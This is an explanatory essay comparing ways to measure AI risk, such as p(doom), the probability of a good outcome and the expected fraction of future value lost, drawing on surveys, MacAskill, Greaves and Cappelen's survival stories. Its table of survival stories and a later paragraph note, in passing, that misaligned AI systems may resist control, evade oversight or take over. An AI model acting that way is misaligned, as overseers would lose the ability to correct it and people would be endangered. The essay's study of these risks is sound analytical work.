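An official would think that sharing achieves nothing if they looked only at p(doom), and that security achieves nothing if they looked only at the probability of a good outcome.

### Bostrom's "maxipok" rule

Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule has a positive target. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article published by Forethought, quotes his proposal that people pursuing the impartial good should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". He uses "the impartial good" to mean what is best when everyone's interests count equally, including those of future people.

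An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, so maximising the probability of an OK outcome (maxipok) is the same as minimising the total risk of existential catastrophe. P(doom) is the part of that risk that comes from AI. Bostrom had already argued that people who want to maximise total well-being should make reducing the total risk their top priority.

His standard requires more than survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of an AI that takes control and makes the future almost worthless, but keeps some humans alive as people have done with giant pandas. That outcome would not be OK, even though humanity would survive.

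Bostrom also said that his approach is most useful if nearly all likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if there are many degrees in between. He suggested that many civilisations that become good enough will gradually approach the best course open to them. If that happened in all of Gita's in-between futures, her probability of a good outcome would rise from 30% to 80%, and she would no longer need two measures. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the rule on the grounds that the value of the future will probably vary by degrees.

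### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 of them took part in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. For one question, respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the question left out futures in which nobody builds such machines.

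*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They make up about a third of all respondents. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

AI Impacts concluded that few researchers are confident optimists or pessimists, and that those with high hopes usually have serious fears too. A researcher's hopes are therefore a poor guide to how much danger they see. For example, two optimists might both give 60% to good outcomes, but one might give 1% to an extremely bad outcome and the other 20%.

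*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the latest round of the survey. AI Impacts published this round in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues in 2023 and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

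The survey's median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling of the median may exaggerate the change. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been lower if slightly more had chosen 5%.

The survey is better evidence about academic researchers than about people at the leading AI companies. Those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts sampled, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

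### Whether the wording changes the answer

People might give different estimates if asked for the probability of a good outcome instead of the probability of doom. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that the way the survey asked researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The question with five outcomes is less open to this objection because it also mentions good results. The median researcher in 2023 still gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, both on that question and on each of the three that asked about extinction more directly.

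Other differences in wording do have large effects. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% in 2023, depending on the question. In the 2024 survey, they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, they gave an even chance by 2098. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to automate every occupation, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by real differences between the two events.

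*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of the danger of 50.5% beforehand, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey. The organisers had adapted AI Impacts' question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to imagine that nobody would slow AI down. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about existential risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

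People can also take a risk seriously without naming it as their main concern. Portfolio mentions another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could give any answer when asked for their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk.

None of these comparisons changes only whether the question asks about success or failure. A cleaner test would randomly assign half of a group to estimate the chance of catastrophe and the other half to estimate the chance of avoiding it. The two average answers should add up to 100%, so averages of, say, 15% and 70% would show that the framing mattered.

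### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue for starting with the good outcome. When people list the ways AI could destroy humanity, listeners tend to dismiss each one as speculation. Cappelen and his colleagues want optimists to explain how humanity will survive, because those explanations may be just as speculative. They describe four possible explanations.

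| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What to do if this story is the best hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI | AI is improving quickly with enormous investment, and millions of human-level systems might be dangerous enough | Work on less dramatic harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | The whole world has to agree, although each country could gain by continuing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
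| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | AI systems may compete with people for resources or resist control | Do alignment research and treat AI systems as partners |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks add up over thousands of years | Build better tools for detecting and disabling them |

The paper considers whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and such a long period makes oversight especially difficult. If oversight had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, humanity would have about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

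The paper's standard for survival is also modest. It rules out extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but it allows for AI systems governing humanity if people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The four stories therefore lead to a chance of avoiding catastrophe, not the probability of a good outcome.

To estimate P(doom), people consider the stories in order and ask how likely each is to fail if all the earlier ones have failed. They then multiply the four probabilities:

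P(doom) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Here f₁ is the chance that there is no technical plateau, f₂ is the chance that there is no cultural plateau if the first story fails, and so on. The table gives the paper's examples, with each story's chance of success if the earlier ones fail.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
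| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly gives this as the ratio of their chances of survival, which are about 34% and 99.99% and so differ only by a factor of three. The same disagreement can therefore look enormous or modest, depending on whether people compare the probabilities of doom or of survival.

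Cappelen and his colleagues conclude that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep P(doom) below 5%, they must think alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75% of the time if both plateaus failed. The calculation is correct, but an optimist may believe success is that likely, so the conclusion depends on how serious the difficulties with alignment and oversight are.

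The stories also affect one another. AI systems whose goals conflict with people's will probably try to evade oversight, so oversight may be less likely to work when alignment has failed. If the moderate optimist lowered oversight's chance of success from 50% to 20% for this reason, P(doom) would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

### Steps to survival and steps to disaster

Other writers, including Joe Carlsmith and Leonard Dung, start with steps that together lead to disaster. The calculation is the same if each step amounts to the failure of one survival story. For example, the step "Scientists learn to build extremely powerful AI" is true exactly when there is no technical plateau.

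In practice, the two lists could still produce different answers. Suppose Hugo doubts every survival story and gives each a 20% chance of success if the earlier ones fail. His P(doom) is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. On another day, he considers the four matching steps to disaster, doubts those too, and gives each a 60% chance, so his P(doom) is about 13%. The probabilities for each story and its matching step should add up to 100%, but his add up to only 80%. Answering both sets of questions would show him that his estimates are inconsistent, but not which ones to change.

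An incomplete list makes people overestimate the danger if they are listing ways to survive, and underestimate it if they are listing ways for disaster to happen. For example, adding a fifth survival story with a 50% chance of success would cut the pessimist's P(doom) from 66% to 33%.

The survival stories are more useful than the overall probability calculated from them because each suggests different actions. The paper's most surprising point about the cultural plateau is that preventing a smaller disaster could make a ban on AI research less likely. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI system in 2030 from destroying a small city, so nobody bans further research. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research that led to the second.

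Someone who expects a ban to save humanity may therefore prefer to hold companies liable after accidents, while someone who relies on oversight will want to prevent accidents. But the hope of a ban is a weak reason to allow an accident that would certainly kill people and might not lead to a ban. Cappelen and his colleagues accept that a single accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban. Campaigners can also argue for a ban using near misses, which kill no one.

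Someone who knows which story is most promising still has to ask how much their work would help. If the alignment fan could raise alignment's chance of success from 50% to 60%, P(doom) would fall from 21.6% to 17.3%. Raising oversight's chance from 40% to 50% would lower P(doom) to 18%. These results are so close that the alignment fan should probably work on oversight if it is much easier to improve.

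### Whether the positive measure guides decisions better

Estimating the probability of a good outcome can show the benefits of projects that leave p(doom) unchanged, as it did with the sharing programme. But people first have to agree on what counts as a good outcome, which is harder than agreeing that extinction is bad.

A probability of a good outcome means little without a standard for what counts as good, and that standard can be modest or extremely demanding. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to meet a modest standard, a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities of success. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a far more demanding standard, a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, cooperation replaces war,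 and nature recovers. Someone could reasonably give a 60% probability to a positive effect on the United States and 5% to this utopia.

Like p(doom), the probability of a good outcome is an average over everything people might do, so anyone choosing a policy still needs a separate probability for each option.

AI Impacts came closer to a question about choices when it asked researchers which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In the 2024 survey, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. About half of the researchers put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least about a sixth of them put the risk that high but didn't prefer a slower pace.

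Even accurate figures for each option may not settle the choice. Suppose a long ban on superintelligence would change Gita's estimates as follows.

| Policy | Catastrophe | Neither | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Ban | 5% | 85% | 10% |

The ban lowers both p(doom) and the probability of a good outcome, so whether to support it depends on which of the two someone is trying to optimise. The better choice depends on how good the in-between futures are. If a good outcome is worth 100 units and a catastrophe 0, the ban has the higher expected value only if an in-between future is worth more than about 57.

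## The expected fraction of future value lost

To decide about the ban, Gita needs to put a value on the in-between futures. The expected fraction of value lost includes a value for every possible future, on a scale where a future of no value is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. To calculate it, Gita multiplies each future's value by its probability, adds up the results and subtracts the sum from 1.

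Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 and each of her good outcomes is worth 1.

| Value of an in-between future | Expected loss without the ban | Expected loss with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 30.5% |

The ban lowers p(doom) by the same amount in both rows, but it lowers the expected loss only in the second.

Some futures may be worse than no future, and so have a value below 0, for instance if vast numbers of beings suffer and hardly anyone is happy. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future worth −1 and a 90% chance of one worth 0.1. The expected value is −0.01 and the expected loss is 101%, so immediate extinction would be slightly better on average. A catastrophe worth −1 adds no more to P(doom) than an equally likely one worth 0.

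### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). S is the probability that humanity avoids a future of roughly zero value this century. F is how good the future will be on average if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the best feasible future.

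MacAskill illustrates this with an example close to his own views, in which the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% as much as the best one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best, so the expected loss is 92%. If AI is the only threat to survival, p(doom) in this example is 20%.

| Change | S | F | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
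| Remove all risk to survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Make every surviving future the best feasible one | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92 points |
| Make surviving futures slightly better | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |

If the risk of doom is 20% and a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best possible one, guaranteeing survival would raise expected value by only 2 percentage points, from 8% to 10%. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising its worth from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

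Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, makes the model more precise. It defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's probability distribution, so they see only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a better one. A future counts as having almost no value if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

The ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]. The last row of this table adds a pessimist to MacAskill and Trammell's examples.

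| S | F | Expected loss | Gain from perfecting the future, divided by gain from guaranteeing survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 92% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 68% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 50% | 95% | 0.1 |

Flourishing is the larger problem whenever S, the probability of survival, is greater than F, the value of a surviving future as a fraction of the best possible one. If F is 10%, survival becomes the larger problem only when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 90%. Two people who accept that value of F but put the risk at 20% and 60% should therefore agree that flourishing is the larger problem, although it is 36 times larger by the first person's estimate and 6 times larger by the second's.

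Nobody can solve either problem completely, so comparing smaller steps is more realistic. On MacAskill's figures, raising F by one percentage point does 8 times as much good as raising S by the same amount. Removing 1% of the shortfall in F does 36 times as much good as removing 1% of the shortfall in S. The right comparison for a donor depends on what the projects would achieve.

### Whether the larger problem should come first

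Working on an enormous problem can still be a poor use of money if nobody can do much about it. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view. Work on flourishing includes preventing a few people from seizing power, giving AI systems good values, deciding what rights digital beings should have, and agreeing on who may use resources in space. It is hard to know how much of this anyone could achieve today.

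MacAskill and Trammell expect work on flourishing to stay neglected. Most people don't want to die, so spending on survival should grow as the danger becomes clearer, but hardly anyone cares as much about making the best use of distant solar systems. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, so an extra dollar should do more good there.

But that lack of interest also makes progress harder. People who don't care about distant solar systems have to be persuaded to care, while people who want to live only need to learn that they are in danger. Rights for AI systems or rules for space would also probably require laws and treaties, whereas a single company can research how to control AI and a single country can stockpile protective equipment against pandemics. And many of these questions will become urgent only after AI has transformed the world, when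 today's work may be irrelevant and AI systems could do much of the thinking.

MacAskill and Trammell also see reasons for hope. About a decade ago, they doubted that anyone could do much about AI takeover, but researchers and new organisations have since found useful work. People can also start with smaller versions of the later problems. For example, rules about mining asteroids could set a precedent for resources outside the solar system.

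They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, which roughly cancels out its advantage from being more neglected. That leaves the difference in scale, which they put at about 100 to 1. Taken literally, these figures make flourishing about 100 times more important to work on. MacAskill claims only that the two are comparably important, because he has so little confidence in the tractability estimate. That caution is sensible, since if one guess were off by a factor of 100, the whole advantage would disappear. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* on existential choices, though, suspects that improving the future is not much less tractable than preventing extinction.

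The two factors can also depend on each other. In one of MacAskill and Trammell's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is 20% and the average value is 10%, as in the first illustration. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save is therefore worth 1.9% of the best on average, about a fifth of the 10% average across both worlds.

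The dependence could also work the other way. If computers can run far more capable AI than anyone yet knows how to build, AI takeover is more likely, but a future without a takeover could also be much better. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing than the example of the badly run world, though they call the matter debatable.

Pessimists also have trouble planning for the futures in which humanity survives. If survival has only a 1% chance, most of those futures involve some surprise, and surprises are hard to plan for. For example, a law that shifts power from AI companies to governments might improve the future if humanity survives because governments turn out to be unusually wise, but make it worse if humanity survives because foolish governments start a war that happens to stop AI development. So even a pessimist who thinks the best futures are hundreds of times better than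 ordinary ones may do better to work on survival.

### Lost potential and lost expected value

The idea of measuring lost value comes from attempts to define an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's best-known definition covers premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In 2015, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed another definition, an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

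In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compares these approaches and thinks that definitions based on potential work only if "potential" means expected value. If it meant the value of the best future still possible, the definitions would exclude some obvious catastrophes. In one of her cases, a totalitarian government takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. An excellent future is still possible, so the value of the best possible future hasn't fallen. But if a free future is worth 8% of the best and the dictatorship is worth nothing, expected value has fallen from 8% to 0.08%.

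"Potential" could instead mean how well things would go if humanity did the best it could. Greaves rejects this too, since many catastrophes are bad because people won't do the best they can. A dictatorship would hardly count as a loss if we assumed that the dictator would act well.

If an existential catastrophe were defined by the value that an event actually destroys, nobody could be sure that a takeover was one until they knew how long it would last. Trivial acts could also count as catastrophes. Helping someone across the road might slightly change which people are born later, and one of them might become a permanent dictator. Greaves doesn't think this definition would lead anyone to make bad decisions, but it is an odd use of the word "catastrophe".

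She tentatively prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that reduces the expected value of humanity's future by a large fraction of the loss that immediate, painless extinction would cause. The fraction might be 90%, although she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

This fraction measures loss from the future's expected value, whereas MacAskill measures from the best feasible future. On MacAskill's figures, the expected future is worth 8% of the best feasible one, so immediate extinction would remove 8 points. An event that removed 7.5 of those points would be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition. The other 92 points would not count as a catastrophe, because people already expect that shortfall.

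In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else hopes to overthrow it. If people discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, but it was the takeover that made the future worse. Greaves therefore counts only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. By the same distinction, a government's decision to sign an AI treaty can change the future's value, while the news that other governments have signed one changes only the estimate of that value.

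Her last case is a sadist who creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims outnumber the people expected to live after 2200, but by then the sadist is dead and life has returned to normal. The torture might destroy as much expected value as extinction would. It wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires permanent damage, but the expected fraction of value lost would include all the value it destroyed.

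### Christiano's estimate and Bensinger's survey

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, told Filan (2021) that he often thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, because he doesn't draw a sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation, which already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he would expect a loss close to 100%.

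Converting Christiano's estimate into a p(doom) requires knowing how bad the failures would be. If every failure destroyed 90% of the future's value, an expected loss of 10–20% would imply an 11–22% chance of failure. The same expected loss could also come from a 40% chance of failures that destroy between a quarter and a half of the value.

The estimate also doesn't cover everything that could go wrong with AI. Christiano worries that AI will change how people think about what they want, leaving them with poor values that they are content with. Nobody would notice the mistake or try to correct it. Such a loss belongs in the expected fraction, but most people wouldn't call it doom.

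It is also unclear which losses to blame on AI. Christiano expects AI to make history move much faster, so a nuclear war that might have been centuries away could come within a few years. He compares blaming AI for such a war to blaming the industrial revolution for nuclear war. It is reasonable either to count such wars as losses from AI or to leave them out, but an estimate of the value lost to AI could be much higher if it includes them.

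Christiano told Filan that humanity couldn't take many 20% losses of its potential before none was left. Three such losses would leave about half of it, and ten would leave 11%. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, he made a similar argument for optimism. He thinks one should doubt, before looking at the details, that any particular problem reduces the expected value of the future by 10%. A hundred such problems would leave less than 0.003% of that value.

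That reasoning assumes the future is worth a lot to begin with. On MacAskill's figures, the expected loss is 92%, equivalent to 24 successive losses of 10%. Someone who accepts those figures has much less reason to doubt that AI could cause one of those 10% losses.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked a similar question in a May 2021 survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. He asked how likely each of two causes was to make the future worth drastically less than it could have been, and *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces both questions.

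| Reason for the loss | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

One person answered about 2% to both questions, while another answered 98% and 96%. A third, who answered 20% and 90%, thought that safety research was necessary but that many other things would also have to go right. Only 38% of the people Bensinger contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply, so the averages are a weak guide to what the field thinks.

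Bensinger asked for the probability of a drastic loss, whereas Christiano estimated the expected size of the loss. A 30% chance of losing 90% of the future's value is an expected loss of 27%, but a 30% chance of losing half of it is an expected loss of 15%. One respondent pointed out that "drastically less than it could have been" might describe either the end of the world or a wonderful future that could have been far better, and gave a probability between the answers to those two versions.

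On MacAskill's figures, the probability of a drastic loss would depend heavily on which of these two meanings is used. Suppose one surviving future in 20 is the best feasible one and the rest are worth about 5% as much, so that surviving futures average about 10% of the best feasible value. The probability is 20% if a drastic loss means that the future has almost no value, and 96% if it means that the future loses more than half of its possible value. The expected loss is 92% in either case, because calculating it doesn't require a line between drastic losses and smaller ones.

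### When a yes-or-no probability is enough

If every surviving future were worth 1 and every catastrophe 0, the expected fraction of value lost would equal the probability of catastrophe, and a second measure would be unnecessary. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that Bostrom's maxipok rule depends on an assumption close to this, which they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, nearly all likely futures are either almost worthless or extremely good, and no action can lead to anything in between.

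MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe without the action and P₁ the chance with it. Let K₀ and K₁ be the average value of a future without catastrophe in each case. The total effect is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first part is the value of making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of making the other futures better. If Dichotomy holds, the second part is close to zero.

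In their example, terrorists have a 1% chance of using biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would remove this risk but would make every later period 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05. The government does more harm than good, but following maxipok would mean creating it. It would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

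One defence of Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that good enough civilisations will gradually approach the best course open to them. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments that could change his mind. A related defence is that people who become rich enough will satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to own more than everybody else. People may also be wrong about what is good, and could spend their wealth on building temples to their god.

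Value may also have an upper limit, and the "common-sense utopia" described earlier, with a hundred billion happy and free people, may already be near it. Hardly anyone would give up that utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. Badness may have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst possible future could be 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of it would then make human survival bad in expectation, which would completely undermine maxipok. A commenter on a forum summary of the article doubts that huge populations would have lives not worth living if people could choose to die, except where someone created suffering as a threat.

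The last defence MacAskill and Assadi consider is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any other likely use. Futures without it would then be almost worthless by comparison. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

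Even if the best use of resources is that much better, different groups may divide the resources. If one group controls 30% of them and uses them perfectly while the others waste theirs, the future is worth about 0.3 of the best possible future. Such a division could last if groups can easily defend the star systems they settle. Someone unsure whether futures fall into two classes should also give some probability to the futures in between.

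Another defence of maxipok is that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects. The effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values might all fade over thousands of years. MacAskill and Assadi think AI could make such effects last, because an AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly and check the copies for changes. They consider it at least as likely that some values or institutions will become permanent this century as that humanity will go extinct.

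One reader of the forum summary defended maxipok by pointing out that Bostrom presented it as a rule of thumb. To refute it, critics would have to show that another rule does better in practice, not just that maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer. This reader also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse may leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been. Those changes would then be existential catastrophes too, and maxipok would be right about most permanent changes for the worse.

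Another reader argued that dividing resources could support Dichotomy. If thousands of groups settle space, their successes and failures will average out, so every surviving future will be worth about the same and nobody will be able to change the average much. That seems right if the groups' values are independent. But if they all inherit their laws or AI systems from one source, a mistake in that source would affect them all.

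A practical objection is that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future. This is a good reason to base a treaty on the probability of catastrophe. It is a weaker reason for a government to use that probability when setting its own AI policy, because the government may have to choose between a safer future and a freer one.

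### Disagreement about the scale

People with the same forecasts can expect very different losses. Suppose Jamal and Kate both see a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of the common-sense utopia. Jamal thinks making the utopia larger would add little, so he values the utopia at 0.95. Kate thinks twice as many happy people would be twice as good. Since the utopia uses only a tiny part of the accessible universe, she values it at almost 0.

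| | p(doom) | Expected loss | Gain from removing all risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal | 20% | 24% | 19 points |
| Kate | 20% | almost 100% | almost nothing |

Kate expects the same outcomes as Jamal but has higher standards, so someone who heard only their expected losses might wrongly conclude that she foresees a disaster. Their priorities should still differ. Jamal has good reason to concentrate on preventing extinction, while Kate should care more about who will settle space and what they will do there. Each should state their probabilities and values separately so that the source of the disagreement is clear.

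The expected loss can also change when the future we expect hasn't, which makes it a poor guide to urgency. If scientists discovered that the best feasible future was twice as good as MacAskill had thought, a future worth 8% of the best would be worth only 4%, and the loss would rise from 92% to 96%. The discovery alone wouldn't change which action was best, because every option's value relative to the best future would halve.

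The choice is harder for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right, because it depends on how they compare value across theories. Suppose a donor gives equal weight to Jamal's theory and Kate's, and has to choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. If the best future is worth 1 on both theories, the utopia averages 0.475 and the gamble 0.4, so the donor should choose the utopia. But if the donor assumes that a stubbed toe is equally bad on both theories, the best future is worth incomparably more on Kate's theory than on Jamal's, and the donor should choose the gamble. Philosophers don't agree on how to make such comparisons, and MacAskill and Assadi warn that under some methods, the theory that assigns the most value to the future determines every choice.

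The zero point is also open to dispute. Extinction might leave the Earth to another intelligent species, or leave space to aliens who would use it well. MacAskill and Trammell think there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle humanity's part of the universe if no one from Earth did. So a pandemic that killed every human might destroy less value than people suppose. An AI that killed everyone, spread through space and kept aliens out could be much worse, even though people usually count both as extinction.

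Some people would reject the scale altogether. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so it may not matter that extinction would prevent future people from being born. If only people alive today count, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, a future in which they all die at a normal age is poor even if their descendants flourish for a million years. Greaves notes that people who don't regard early extinction as enormously bad could still consider a permanent totalitarian government an existential catastrophe. But they would have to measure its badness against something other than extinction.

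## Asking about the points on which people disagree

Jamal and Kate expect the same futures but disagree about whether twice as many happy people would be twice as good. That question is a crux for them, meaning that its answer would change a person's conclusion. If Kate decided that numbers matter less than she had thought, she would have the same reason as Jamal to focus on preventing extinction. Some people who dislike comparing totals would rather look for cruxes.

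The value of information is how much better a decision someone can expect to make if they learn the answer to a question first. It is zero if every possible answer leads to the same choice, even if the answer would change what they believe.

Suppose the foundation is again choosing between inspections, which are better if the baseline risk is above 20%, and the medical programme, which is better if it is below. The table shows three questions the foundation could pay researchers to answer, each with two equally likely answers. Leo, a third adviser, puts the baseline risk at 19%.

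| Adviser | What the answer would show | Best choice | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (60%) | The risk is 30% or 90% | Inspections in both cases | 0 |
| Leo (19%) | The risk is 16% or 22% | Medical programme at 16%, inspections at 22% | 0.25 units |
| Ben (60%) | Inspections remove two fifths of the risk or none of it | Inspections if they work, medical programme if they don't | 1 unit |

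The answer to Ben's first question would move his estimate by 30 percentage points but make no difference to the grant. The answer to Leo's would move his estimate by only 3 points, but it would reverse his choice half the time. Without an answer, he would pick the medical programme, which has an expected value of 85.05 units. With an answer, the expected value would be either 88.2 or 82.4, for an average of 85.3.

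Ben's second question, whether inspections work, is worth the most, although the answer would leave his baseline at 60%. Without the answer, inspections have an expected value of 52 units. With it, he would get 64 units from inspections if they work or 42 from the medical programme if they don't, an average of 53. On his figures, the foundation should pay for a trial of inspections and spend nothing on finding out whether the risk is 30% or 90%.

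### Exchanging evidence instead of conclusions

Some critics of p(doom) suggest that people tell each other how much a piece of evidence changed their estimate, rather than the estimate itself. In their example, a pessimist called Gloomer starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, for no particular reason. He then learns of a promising technique for aligning AI that solves part of the problem, and his odds fall to 9 to 1.

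The technique divided Gloomer's odds of doom by 11, but if a friend asks for his p(doom), he will say 90%, which sounds like terrible news. A friend who accepts his reading of the evidence should instead divide her own odds by 11, which would take her from 50% to about 8%, or from 20% to about 2%. If she started at 20% and averaged that with his 90%, she would end up at 55%, and an encouraging discovery would have made her much more worried.

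The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities:

odds of doom afterwards = odds of doom before × P(evidence | doom) / P(evidence | no doom)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if doom is coming divided by its probability if not. For Gloomer it is 1/11.

Under ideal conditions, people could reach agreement by exchanging only their conclusions. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities must end up with the same probabilities if their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting points is a problem in practice. Gloomer's 90% reflects his temperament as well as his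 evidence, and a listener can't tell how much comes from each.

Exchanging conclusions can also make people count the same evidence twice. Suppose two people guess how many beans are in a jar, and the first writes 1,000. The second, an expert, was going to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and writes 3,000. The expert's answer may be more accurate as a result, but the average of the two guesses falls from 3,000 to 2,000, because the first guess now counts in both. Someone who averages published doom estimates has the same problem if the forecasters have read each other's numbers. Exchanging evidence doesn't remove the problem entirely. If two friends each report that the same paper led them to divide their odds by 11, the listener should divide her own odds by 11, not by 121.

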